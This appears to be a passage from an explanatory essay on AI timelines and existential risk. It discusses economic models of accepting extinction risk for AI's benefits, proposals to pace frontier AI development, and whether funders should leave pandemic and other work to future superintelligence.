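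The disagreement is much larger when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year from the same 50% start, launching at once is best under the person-affecting formula, while waiting about 170 years, until the risk is 9%, is best under the impersonal one. Waiting that long would raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 77%, but nobody alive today would benefit unless aging were cured by other means.

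### What economic growth is worth

Some people hope that AI will make everyone far richer, whether or not it cures aging. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk that wealth would justify.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their yearly consumption, and society should stop using the AI once that multiple reaches ten.

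How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should then use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a total risk of one in three. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in any of these cases. Jones made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

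Jones's second model treats the risk from AI as a one-time transition risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly chance of dying. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, depending on the scenario. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculated the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

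| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. Dying would therefore lose 6 points for each year of life, while becoming infinitely rich would add only 1. But longer life adds more years, which are what extinction takes away. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes a 25% extinction risk acceptable even without growth. If AI instead gave people the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula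 would be about 50% for γ = 2 and infinite consumption.

So expecting AI to cure aging gives society a much stronger reason to accept extinction risk than expecting it to make people rich. The expected wealth gives little reason to accept that risk, at least for the values of γ that Jones considers more plausible.

In this model, the effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings only growth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk above 90%. Jones explains that future generations would live longer too, so counting their lives means counting their extra years. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50% risk.

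Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever, so this need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If people could launch AI in 40 years at a much lower risk, nearly all those future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of his model posted online, included pauses. Its author reported in 2025 that a coding error had distorted the original results, and that with the corrected code a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions.

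Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Jones's models assume that there is no extinction risk without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption and argue that technological progress in general can make humanity safer, even if some of it is dangerous.

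In their basic model, the yearly risk depends on the current level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.1% yearly risk before it reaches safety. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed cuts it to about 4.9%. If humanity never reaches safety, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping permanently in the dangerous stage would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would never end.

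Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, they spend more on safety, because they lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. Risk first rises, because new technologies are dangerous, and later falls as safety spending catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. That assumption makes growth in general look safer, even though it also makes Jones cautious about AI.

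But the effect is small in their own example, where the current risk is about 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-time extinction risk of just over 1% from speeding up would cancel the gain. In the delay formula, by contrast, ten years of safety work can cut a 50% risk from AI to 18%.

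The argument depends heavily on where the danger comes from. If it comes from inventing a technology rather than living with it, a danger called transition risk, getting through quickly may not help. If doubling the pace of development exactly doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same because development takes half as long. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, for example because researchers have less time to notice mistakes, hurrying raises the total unless people add enough safety measures in response. The danger from the arrival of superintelligence looks more like transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that stopping completely is the safest option if inventing things is the only source of danger.

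Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, which isn't the case if AI development speeds up while safety research continues at its old pace. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and a technology advances faster than they do, reducing humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero.

The argument about safety spending assumes that governments respond well to risk. If they respond badly enough, slowing down may be safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a further problem for AI-controlled economies. If developers fix the AI's values before anyone recognizes the danger from rising consumption, the extra safety spending may never happen.

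Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose AI regulation, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but a much weaker one against slowing AI while work on medicine, pandemic defense and AI safety continues.

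### Objections to waiting

Delaying AI prolongs the danger from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, as people who want AI sooner often point out. The delay formula already includes this danger, which is why it gives a best wait of 39 years rather than an endless one. If the danger is 1% a year rather than 0.1%, the best wait drops to 17 years, so estimates of these risks matter more here than in the case for speed. But even at 1% a year, launching immediately at a 50% risk would be a mistake if safety work could cut that risk by a tenth every year.

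A more serious problem is that the people who control AI may not face the same risks as humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war might launch AI while the risk from AI is still 9%. It might do so even if the yearly chance of human extinction is only 0.1% and everyone else would do better to wait until the AI risk falls to 1%. Agreeing that safety comes first does not prevent this, because the government might be acting sensibly by its own standards. People who want a delay need to make waiting safer for the governments and companies that would otherwise hurry.

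Another objection is that people might waste the extra time. If the current risk from AI is 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting makes sense only if the risk from AI falls by at least 0.08 percentage points a year. This is a small reduction, so proponents of delay can reply that even mediocre safety research would achieve it. The reply works if the delay keeps safety research running and careful developers in the lead. Otherwise, the risk could easily fall by less than that, or not at all.

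Bostrom's rule "maxipok" tells people to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The research group Forethought objects to this aim in "Against Maxipok", which argues that survival is not the only thing that matters for the long term, because humanity could survive and still have a much worse future than it might have had. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives is worth 20 points out of a possible 100. Raising the chance of survival to 95% would add one point on average, while instead raising the value of that future to 30 points would add nine.

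People who accept this still shouldn't hurry just to get the benefits a few years earlier, because a future that stays slightly better for a billion years is also worth far more than an earlier start. They might want a longer delay to give more people a say in how to use superintelligence. Or they might want a particular developer to move faster because they expect its rivals to do something worse with the technology. Bostrom's argument for delay is incomplete in such cases, because a delay can change who builds superintelligence as well as how likely humanity is to survive it.

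### Amodei's extra year or two

Some people who expect the largest benefits from AI also want to slow it down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He knows the harm a delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless. He asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

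The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to make it safer. He thinks the time would be particularly valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. This resembles Bostrom's idea that safety research speeds up once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. But Amodei wants to slow capability research before the most dangerous systems exist, while Bostrom would usually reach that nearly finished stage quickly and then pause.

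Amodei does not say how many deaths each year of delay would cause, or how far it would lower the risk. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths, or 1.5% of the world's population. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1.5 percentage points. That seems a modest requirement if the risk is 10% or 20% and two years could reduce it greatly. If the risk is only 1%, even eliminating it would not justify a two-year delay by this calculation. The calculation leaves out future generations, so people don't need to accept *Astronomical Waste* to agree with him.

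He also argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among democracies and, eventually, global coordination. By "pacing" he does not mean halting training, so his proposal is a much smaller change than the 39-year wait in the impersonal calculation.

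In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, how carefully developers build AI matters more than whether they build it.

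The first concrete step was a delay much shorter than a year. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

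## The case for leaving other problems to advanced AI

People who disagree about how soon to build superintelligence can still agree that it would be far better than humans at preventing pandemics and wars if it is aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend. Some of them conclude that most human effort on those problems is now wasted. If they are right, a foundation that funds pandemic defense should move that money to making AI go well.

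### The argument and its three versions

The argument starts from the hope that superintelligence could reduce most other risks. The same hope appears in the case for speed and in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* raises the possibility that an aligned superintelligence would handle the problems that remain after alignment better than humans, even if nobody directed it to.

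People who accept this argument see little point in spending fifteen years on a vaccine platform that advanced AI might design in days. They think alignment is the one problem humans have to solve themselves, because they can't hand it to a machine they don't yet trust. In their view, a dollar does more good spent on alignment, which helps with every other problem at once, than on pandemics, where it buys a temporary improvement at best.

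A 2025 post states the argument in its title, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) One commenter replied that even if AI were certain to eradicate all diseases in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. The poster agreed that this would justify donating if the good outcome were certain, but said that nobody knows whether AI will turn out well. That reply gives people a reason to work on AI because it might go wrong, which is different from the title's argument that they can stop working on problems like malaria because AI will solve them.

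In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research group Rethink Priorities separated three versions of the argument.

- Aligned AI will solve the problem, so human work on it is redundant.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone or do something worse, so solving the problem won't have mattered.
- AI will change the world so much that present plans become obsolete, so it is better to save money and make new plans afterwards.

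People often combine the first two arguments into a dilemma. If AI goes well, it solves the other problems, and if it goes badly, nobody is left to face them. But this leaves out the years before superintelligence arrives and futures in which AI goes fairly well but nuclear weapons still exist.

### How much value is left

An invented example shows which inputs determine how much the first version reduces a project's value. Suppose a project lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic by a fixed share for 50 years, and superintelligence, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 90% after one year, 81% after two and 35% after ten. Adding up these chances over the project's 50 years gives an average of about ten years before superintelligence and forty years after it.

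If superintelligence always ends the risk on arrival, the project is useful for ten years instead of fifty and keeps about 20% of its value. If superintelligence ends the risk only half the time, the project also keeps half the value of the other forty years, which brings the total to 60%.

Suppose the risk is also three times as high in the years before superintelligence, perhaps because weaker AI helps people make pathogens. The first ten years are then worth thirty ordinary years. The later period adds another twenty, so the project is worth fifty ordinary years, which is about its original value.

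In general, let a be the yearly chance that superintelligence arrives and T the number of years the project would work. The share of those years that comes before superintelligence is

s = (1 − (1 − a)^T)/(a × T).

If c is the chance that superintelligence ends the risk, and m is how many times higher the risk is before it arrives, the share of value left is

m × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s).

| Case | Value left |
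|---|---|
| Superintelligence surely ends the risk | 20% |
| The same, but it takes five years to do so | 30% |
| The same as the first case, but superintelligence has a 3% yearly chance of arriving | 52% |
| The same as the first case, but the project lasts three years | 90% |
| Superintelligence ends the risk half the time | 60% |
| Half the time, and the risk is three times as high beforehand | 100% |

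The person who runs the project usually has a good idea of T. Insecticide-treated bednets, for example, last about three years, so even someone fairly confident in the argument has little reason to stop paying for them. The arrival chance a is much less certain, but many people forecast it, and their forecasts can be checked as the years pass.

The least known inputs are c and m. Nobody has seen a superintelligence end any risk, and AI's effect on a danger before superintelligence arrives could differ a lot between pandemics and nuclear war. These inputs can also move the answer from 20% to 100%. Someone who says that work on pandemics is nearly useless has to be confident that c is close to 100% and that m isn't much above one. The project keeps 28% of its value if c is 90% and m is one, and 60% if c is 100% and m is three.

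The example makes two important simplifications. A higher risk makes a project more valuable only if the project removes some of the added danger. Air filters might do that, because they work against many airborne pathogens, but a vaccine against one known virus wouldn't help much if the added danger came from new ones. The example also assumes that benefits start immediately. The director's vaccine platform is due in fifteen years and has only a 21% chance of being ready before superintelligence. If it would work for 50 years once ready, and superintelligence is certain to end the risk, the platform keeps about 4% of the value it would have without superintelligence. The argument for leaving problems to advanced AI is very strong for projects like this.

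On the other side, the example leaves out the extra value of keeping people alive until superintelligence can give them far longer lives.

### From an invention to a solved problem

Clatterbuck and her co-author mostly accept that AI will be good at inventing things. They ask anyone who says AI will solve a problem to explain how, because an invention still has to become reliable and reach the people who need it. That may require new hardware, more energy or data that takes years to collect. In the formula, these obstacles lower c or delay the date when AI ends the risk.

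Clatterbuck and her co-author use HIV as an example. Excellent treatments exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. By one estimate they cite, this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. If a superintelligence invented a better drug, someone would still need to pay for it and distribute it.

Laws and customs can also block a solution. If an aligned AI obeys human laws, people would still have to campaign to change the ones that stand in the way. Clatterbuck and her co-author apply this to factory farming. AI might make cultured meat very cheap, but building the factories would take years, and many people don't want to eat it.

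A commenter thought the estimated delay was too long. AI could skip years of trial and error by designing an efficient process from the start, investors would have far more money, and companies could build many plants at once, so the change might take a couple of years. Clatterbuck conceded that production capacity was a weak part of the case. She put more weight on social and legal barriers, though she wondered whether people would quickly get over their reluctance if the alternatives became far cheaper than meat. The physical obstacles therefore seem weaker than the social and legal ones, at least if the AI is far more capable than human engineers.

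The reply about opponents is harder to answer. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and a company that profits from factory farming will use it to make the farms more efficient. Clatterbuck and her co-author observe that there is no "Big Malaria" that would use AI to make the disease resistant to drugs, although someone building a biological weapon might. By that test, natural pandemics are much easier to leave to AI than engineered ones. Nuclear war may be the hardest problem to leave to AI, because each of the hostile governments would have its own. People who expect one aligned superintelligence to become more powerful than any government can reject this reply, but their argument then depends on that further assumption, and many people would regard that outcome as a danger in itself.

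Clatterbuck and her co-author also doubt that AI will start handling everything at a single moment. They expect many changes, spread over years and reaching some countries and industries much later than others. They recall that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that nuclear weapons would, before the end of the century, lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and older tools such as diplomacy and treaties remained useful. This is only one failed prediction, and nuclear weapons can't do research or run hospitals, as advanced AI might. Still, it is a fair reason not to assume that a powerful technology will quickly replace everything people did before.

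Research is more likely than most other work to be made redundant by advanced AI, because an AI that can do it better could repeat it. Clatterbuck and her co-author expect some exceptions. A superintelligence may at first depend on information that humans have collected, and ethical rules may limit its experiments on people. They also doubt that it will settle moral philosophy, since very intelligent people have argued about that for thousands of years. The need for data collected by humans could matter a good deal to someone choosing between vaccine grants, though the exception for moral philosophy matters little.

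### If AI kills everyone, or changes everything

The second version of the argument reduces the value of other work less than it seems to. If there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, preventing a pandemic will still have been worthwhile in the other 90% of futures. By this reasoning, other work loses about a tenth of its value, and it loses most of its value only if disaster from AI is very likely. As Clatterbuck and her co-author point out, a global nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, but few people think that everyone should therefore work on preventing one.

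Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster from AI is very likely, but they don't dismiss other dangers. On the website for their book, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* calls nuclear war and bioterrorism real threats. It describes AI as uniquely pressing partly because investors spend enormous sums making it more capable, whereas nobody spends tens of billions of dollars creating superviruses. That spending is a reason to think the risk from AI is growing quickly, but it doesn't make a pandemic any less worth preventing.

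Rethink Priorities (2026) built a discount of this kind into the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. For each moral or empirical outlook, the model reduces the value of every fund outside AI risk by a percentage equal to the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe under that outlook. A member of the organization later said in an online discussion that the 40% discount was a personal judgment, made after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies.

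Raising the discount to 90% gave AI only a little more money. The total for catastrophic risks fell, probably because the discount also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. These results depend on the model's design. The model weighs several moral outlooks when setting the budget, so an argument that matters under only some of them can't redirect all the money. But the results do show that a funder can take a large discount seriously without giving nearly everything to AI.

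The third version is that we should wait, because plans made today may not fit the world that AI creates. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that there is nearly always a reason to wait for more information, and that some knowledge will last. Whether chickens can suffer, for example, probably won't depend on who runs the poultry industry. Waiting can also do harm, because if experts leave a field when the funding stops, nobody may be there to help when AI changes it.

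They also suggest that if people have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possible effects may cancel out, leaving the plan as good as before. This seems too generous. A plan that depends on a particular agency, supplier or law can lose all its value if one of them disappears, while an unexpected change will rarely double its value, so great uncertainty is more likely to reduce the value of such plans than to leave it unchanged. The other replies are better, especially for projects that pay off within a few years.

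### Whether the argument also undercuts AI work

If AI will soon do all research better than people, it will do AI safety research better too. And if the future is too unpredictable for plans about pandemics, it may also be too unpredictable for plans about AI policy. Clatterbuck and her co-author conclude that the argument could undermine the case for much of the work it is supposed to favor.

This is clearly right for some AI work. A safety technique designed for today's models, or a detailed proposal for regulating an industry that will look different in five years, could become obsolete as quickly as a vaccine platform.

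But people need the results of the two kinds of work at different times. An aligned superintelligence could take over pandemic defense on the day it arrived, but it couldn't retroactively make its own launch safe. People have to do enough alignment work beforehand, or find some other AI they trust to do it. So the reply is strong against AI work whose benefits would come after the transition, but fairly weak against work that helps people get through it.

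*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes a possible middle course, which is to develop AI at about human level, use it to work on the world's major problems, and delay superintelligence until people understand the philosophical questions better. People could then leave part of the pandemic work, and even part of the safety work, to a less dangerous system. The plan works only if this system is already aligned enough, refuses unethical tasks and can't be tricked into doing them, and if developers stop before they reach superintelligence. It therefore requires quite a lot of safety work and political agreement first.

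### Does undercutting matter if AI work is worth more anyway?

One commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis objected that it addressed the wrong argument. The main reason to favor AI, the commenter wrote, is that it is so important that work to make it go better is worth more than nearly anything else. This reason applies whether or not AI makes other work less valuable.

Suppose the pandemic project would have done 100 units of good per million dollars, and the prospect of superintelligence cuts this to 20. This undercutting changes the director's decision only if an AI grant does between 20 and 100 units per million. The director should choose the AI grant in either case if it does more than 100, and keep the pandemic project in either case if it does less than 20. So if AI work really is worth several times as much as everything else, even before undercutting is counted, the arguments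 about bottlenecks and factory farms don't affect the choice.

The case for putting AI safety ahead of other problems depends on how much good the next dollar would do, not just on the size of the problem. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten for AI and one in 1,000 for nuclear war, with biological risks at about a third of the AI figure. Suppose another $10 million for AI safety would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. A pandemic grant of the same size would do as much if it removed three ten-thousandths of the biological risk, while a nuclear grant would have to remove a hundredth of the nuclear risk. On these estimates, it is hard for a nuclear project to reduce existential risk as much as AI safety work would, but a good pandemic project could easily reduce it more. Estimates of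 what another $10 million would do to any of these risks are largely guesswork.

How much money a field already has also matters. *How to make a difference*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, ranks risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem and describes engineered pandemics as far more neglected than climate change, which receives over ten times as much investment. A field with little funding may have excellent projects waiting for money, even if its total risk is smaller.

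AI work also has to keep its advantage as it receives more money. If the best AI grants do twice as much good as the best pandemic grants, the director should fund those AI grants first. After that, the remaining AI grants may be worse than the pandemic grants that have lost their funding. Rethink Priorities accounts for this by dividing its model budget $2 million at a time and lowering a fund's score as it receives more. AI's advantage justifies moving all the money only if AI work would still be ahead after receiving it.

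One EA Forum writer urged almost everyone who cares mainly about the long-term future to work on AI, arguing that its benefits were so large that they would exceed those of other work even after diminishing returns. In the comments, the writer put "almost everyone" at about 95%, assuming that the first few thousand people to join would each contribute as much as the ones before. The writer also assumed that pandemics almost certainly couldn't cause extinction, because about 1,000 survivors might be enough to rebuild. Another commenter replied that a collapse could cost humanity its long-term future even if some people survived. The comparison between AI and other problems depends far more on that disagreement than on any general claim that AI is important.

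The case that AI outweighs other problems is weaker for people's skills than for money. The same writer listed many AI-related jobs, including communications, project management and politics, and thought that even most biologists should switch. But a list of jobs doesn't show that a biologist would do them better than the other applicants. One commenter pointed out that someone with rare knowledge of nuclear strategy may reduce existential risk more by staying in that field. Anyone who wants her to switch has to show that she would contribute more than the next-best applicant for the AI job, and that this difference is larger than the one between her and her replacement in nuclear safety. A young researcher who hasn't specialized yet has much less to lose by switching.

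Clatterbuck accepted that undercutting wouldn't be an interesting question if AI work always outweighed everything else, but she doubted that it always did. There might be very large opportunities in climate change or factory farming where AI wouldn't help much, and AI might also make some projects more valuable. Her example was a rule that makes it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. If lack of knowledge stops most attackers today, such a rule does only a little good, but it becomes far more useful if AI gives them the knowledge. The commenter thought such cases were rare and that a plan made without considering AI would seldom look much better once AI was considered. That is probably true of most plans, but pandemic defense may well be an exception, because AI could increase the danger before it removes it.

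Another reader worried about motivated reasoning. People who ask whether their current work is still useful will usually find a way to answer yes, but they should ask whether they could now do much more good elsewhere. It would be surprising if the same priorities ranked highest whether or not superintelligence was close. The director can take this concern seriously and still find that some pandemic grants do as much good as the alternatives.

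People who decide that AI outweighs everything else still have to choose what to do about it. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the effective altruism movement should help the world through the transition to very capable AI, and should look well beyond traditional safety research. He recommends neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, their character and their power to persuade people. If he is right, the next dollar might do more good in other work on AI than in technical safety.

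### Spending faster on the present

Some donors give only to people and animals alive today, and won't switch to AI safety however strong the argument is. In 2022 a writer on the EA Forum argued that these donors should still take the arrival of advanced AI into account, and spend somewhat faster if it is coming soon.

The argument relies on a distinction between fast and slow projects. A fast project, such as supplying pain relief, does nearly all its good immediately. A slow one, such as improving education or passing an animal welfare law, does a little good each year for a long time. The writer thought most of the best projects for present beings were slow. But if advanced AI were a year away and would wipe out the later benefits of slow projects, donors should fund only fast ones.

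To study less certain cases, the writer built a model in which donors divide their money between the two kinds of project over time and earn interest on what they haven't spent. The model gives less weight to benefits in later years because AI may have arrived by then. It also includes a chance that donors get a year's warning and can spend everything they have left. In the main example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. When the writer moved the date by which AI is 50% likely from 2040 to 2030, donors did best by spending more on fast projects. The writer offered the model as an illustration and warned that its results were sensitive to the inputs.

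A simpler calculation shows roughly how soon AI would have to arrive for fast projects to match slow ones. Suppose a slow project does one unit of good a year for 20 years, and a fast one does five units immediately. If each year there is a 10% chance that AI arrives and ends the benefits, the slow project does 8.8 units on average, which is still clearly better. The two are about equal when the yearly chance is 20%, or roughly even odds that AI arrives within three years. So the argument gives donors a reason to shift some money to fast projects well before AI is that close, as the best slow ones become fully funded, but not to abandon slow projects because AI might arrive in a decade or two.

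One commenter supposed that most donors of this kind think advanced AI is too unlikely this century to affect their plans. The commenter added that a donor who became convinced otherwise should try to influence the coming changes, and that rushing out quick welfare improvements instead seemed almost like a parody. The writer agreed that it could look that way but expected the idea to become more acceptable as advanced AI got closer. The reply is also somewhat persuasive because so much money is already set aside for present beings and may never go to AI.

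A more serious difficulty is that some slow benefits would still matter after advanced AI arrives. In another forum discussion, MacAskill argued that explosive economic growth would erase most of the gains from making poor people slightly richer today. But a child saved from malaria could live to enjoy that growth, and perhaps a much longer life, so saving her might be worth many times the usual estimate of about 40 healthy years. He therefore favored bednets over deworming, whose main benefit is higher income later on. Someone else in the discussion had advised donors to count only a project's benefits in its first five years. That shortcut is reasonable for projects that raise incomes, but it could leave out nearly all the value of saving a life.

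Donors might also do better by spending more slowly. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out that advanced AI could bring very high investment returns and new opportunities for giving, so donors who don't mind risk should consider saving a decent part of their money. It advises donors who worry about AI safety, or who doubt that such AI will come within a decade, to give more now. The risks of saving include a market crash, governments seizing the gains and donors losing interest. Saving also makes sense only if money can still do a lot of good after advanced AI arrives, so a donor who believes that AI will solve all the other problems has no reason to save.

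## The case for keeping other work and reshaping it

A director who expects AI to become very powerful can still have good reason to keep the foundation's pandemic program. The benefits may be too slow or too uncertain to plan around. Or they may arrive soon but after a dangerous period, in which case the foundation should keep working on pandemics but change which projects it funds.

### Slow diffusion

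The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Invention, in their terms, produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organizing work. Faster invention doesn't by itself speed up innovation, adoption or diffusion.

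Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganized the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

The need for safety slows AI's progress further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think much scientific research is more like driving, because it requires experiments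 on people, which societies rightly limit.

They also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to be wary of any estimate of the chance that superintelligence will end pandemics. But a director who refuses to estimate when superintelligence will arrive still has to decide whether to fund a vaccine platform due in fifteen years, and funding it amounts to betting that superintelligence won't arrive first.

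Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, instead of forecasts. They list three groups of policies that would help whatever happens with AI, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They acknowledge that a fourth group, which includes releasing AI models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Pandemic prevention is among their safer recommendations. They repeat the old complaint that governments invest far too little in it, and would be glad if worries about AI made it more urgent.

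The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, but AI might help people make the changes it requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't try to look beyond AI that is far better than today's but short of superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. So anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely within ten years will find little in the essay about what to do then. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what they write about slow diffusion but objects to calling AI "normal", because it might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

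### Misuse doesn't wait for diffusion

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about its slow effects on jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had never applied their argument about jobs to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to change its procedures before benefiting from AI, as a hospital does. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They added that they don't expect a smooth transition by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

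This is more a clarification than a retreat, since the 2025 essay had already called the risk of bioweapons real. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had made a smaller concession the previous September, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. *At a glance*, a list of their writing that runs to August 2026, still presents the original essay as part of their framework.

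If AI's benefits spread slowly but its misuse doesn't, the period before AI ends the risk of pandemics is both longer and more dangerous. The 50-year project discussed earlier keeps 52% of its value when superintelligence has a 3% chance each year of arriving and ending the risk. If the risk before then is also twice as high, and the project works equally well against the added danger, the project keeps all of its value. So even someone who is sure that superintelligence will eventually end pandemics may have no reason to value the project less.

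Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to use AI to make dangerous compounds. They are less confident in restricting AI models, because openly available ones are only months behind the best. But they admit that resilience needs many government agencies to cooperate, and that the United States is bad at such coordination and has done little so far. Private funders might therefore do a lot of good, though they can't pass the laws that some of these measures need.

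### Four rules for choosing projects

People who expect advanced AI soon need to know which projects still make sense, rather than keep every project that would have been good without it.

One rule is to prefer projects that pay off before advanced AI arrives. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, applied it to personal donations. The writer, a biologist working on lung disease, cited the familiar dilemma that superintelligence will leave either nobody to help or nobody who needs help, and treated it as a reason to give to global health now. In biosecurity, the rule favors projects such as stockpiling protective masks. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving each year and would make the masks unnecessary. A stockpile that lasts five years keeps 82% of its value if the masks are ready immediately, but only 48% if they take five years to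 deliver.

One reply to ScienceMon described two cases in which later giving would still matter. AI could leave billions of people without work or savings, or go well for humans but badly for animals.

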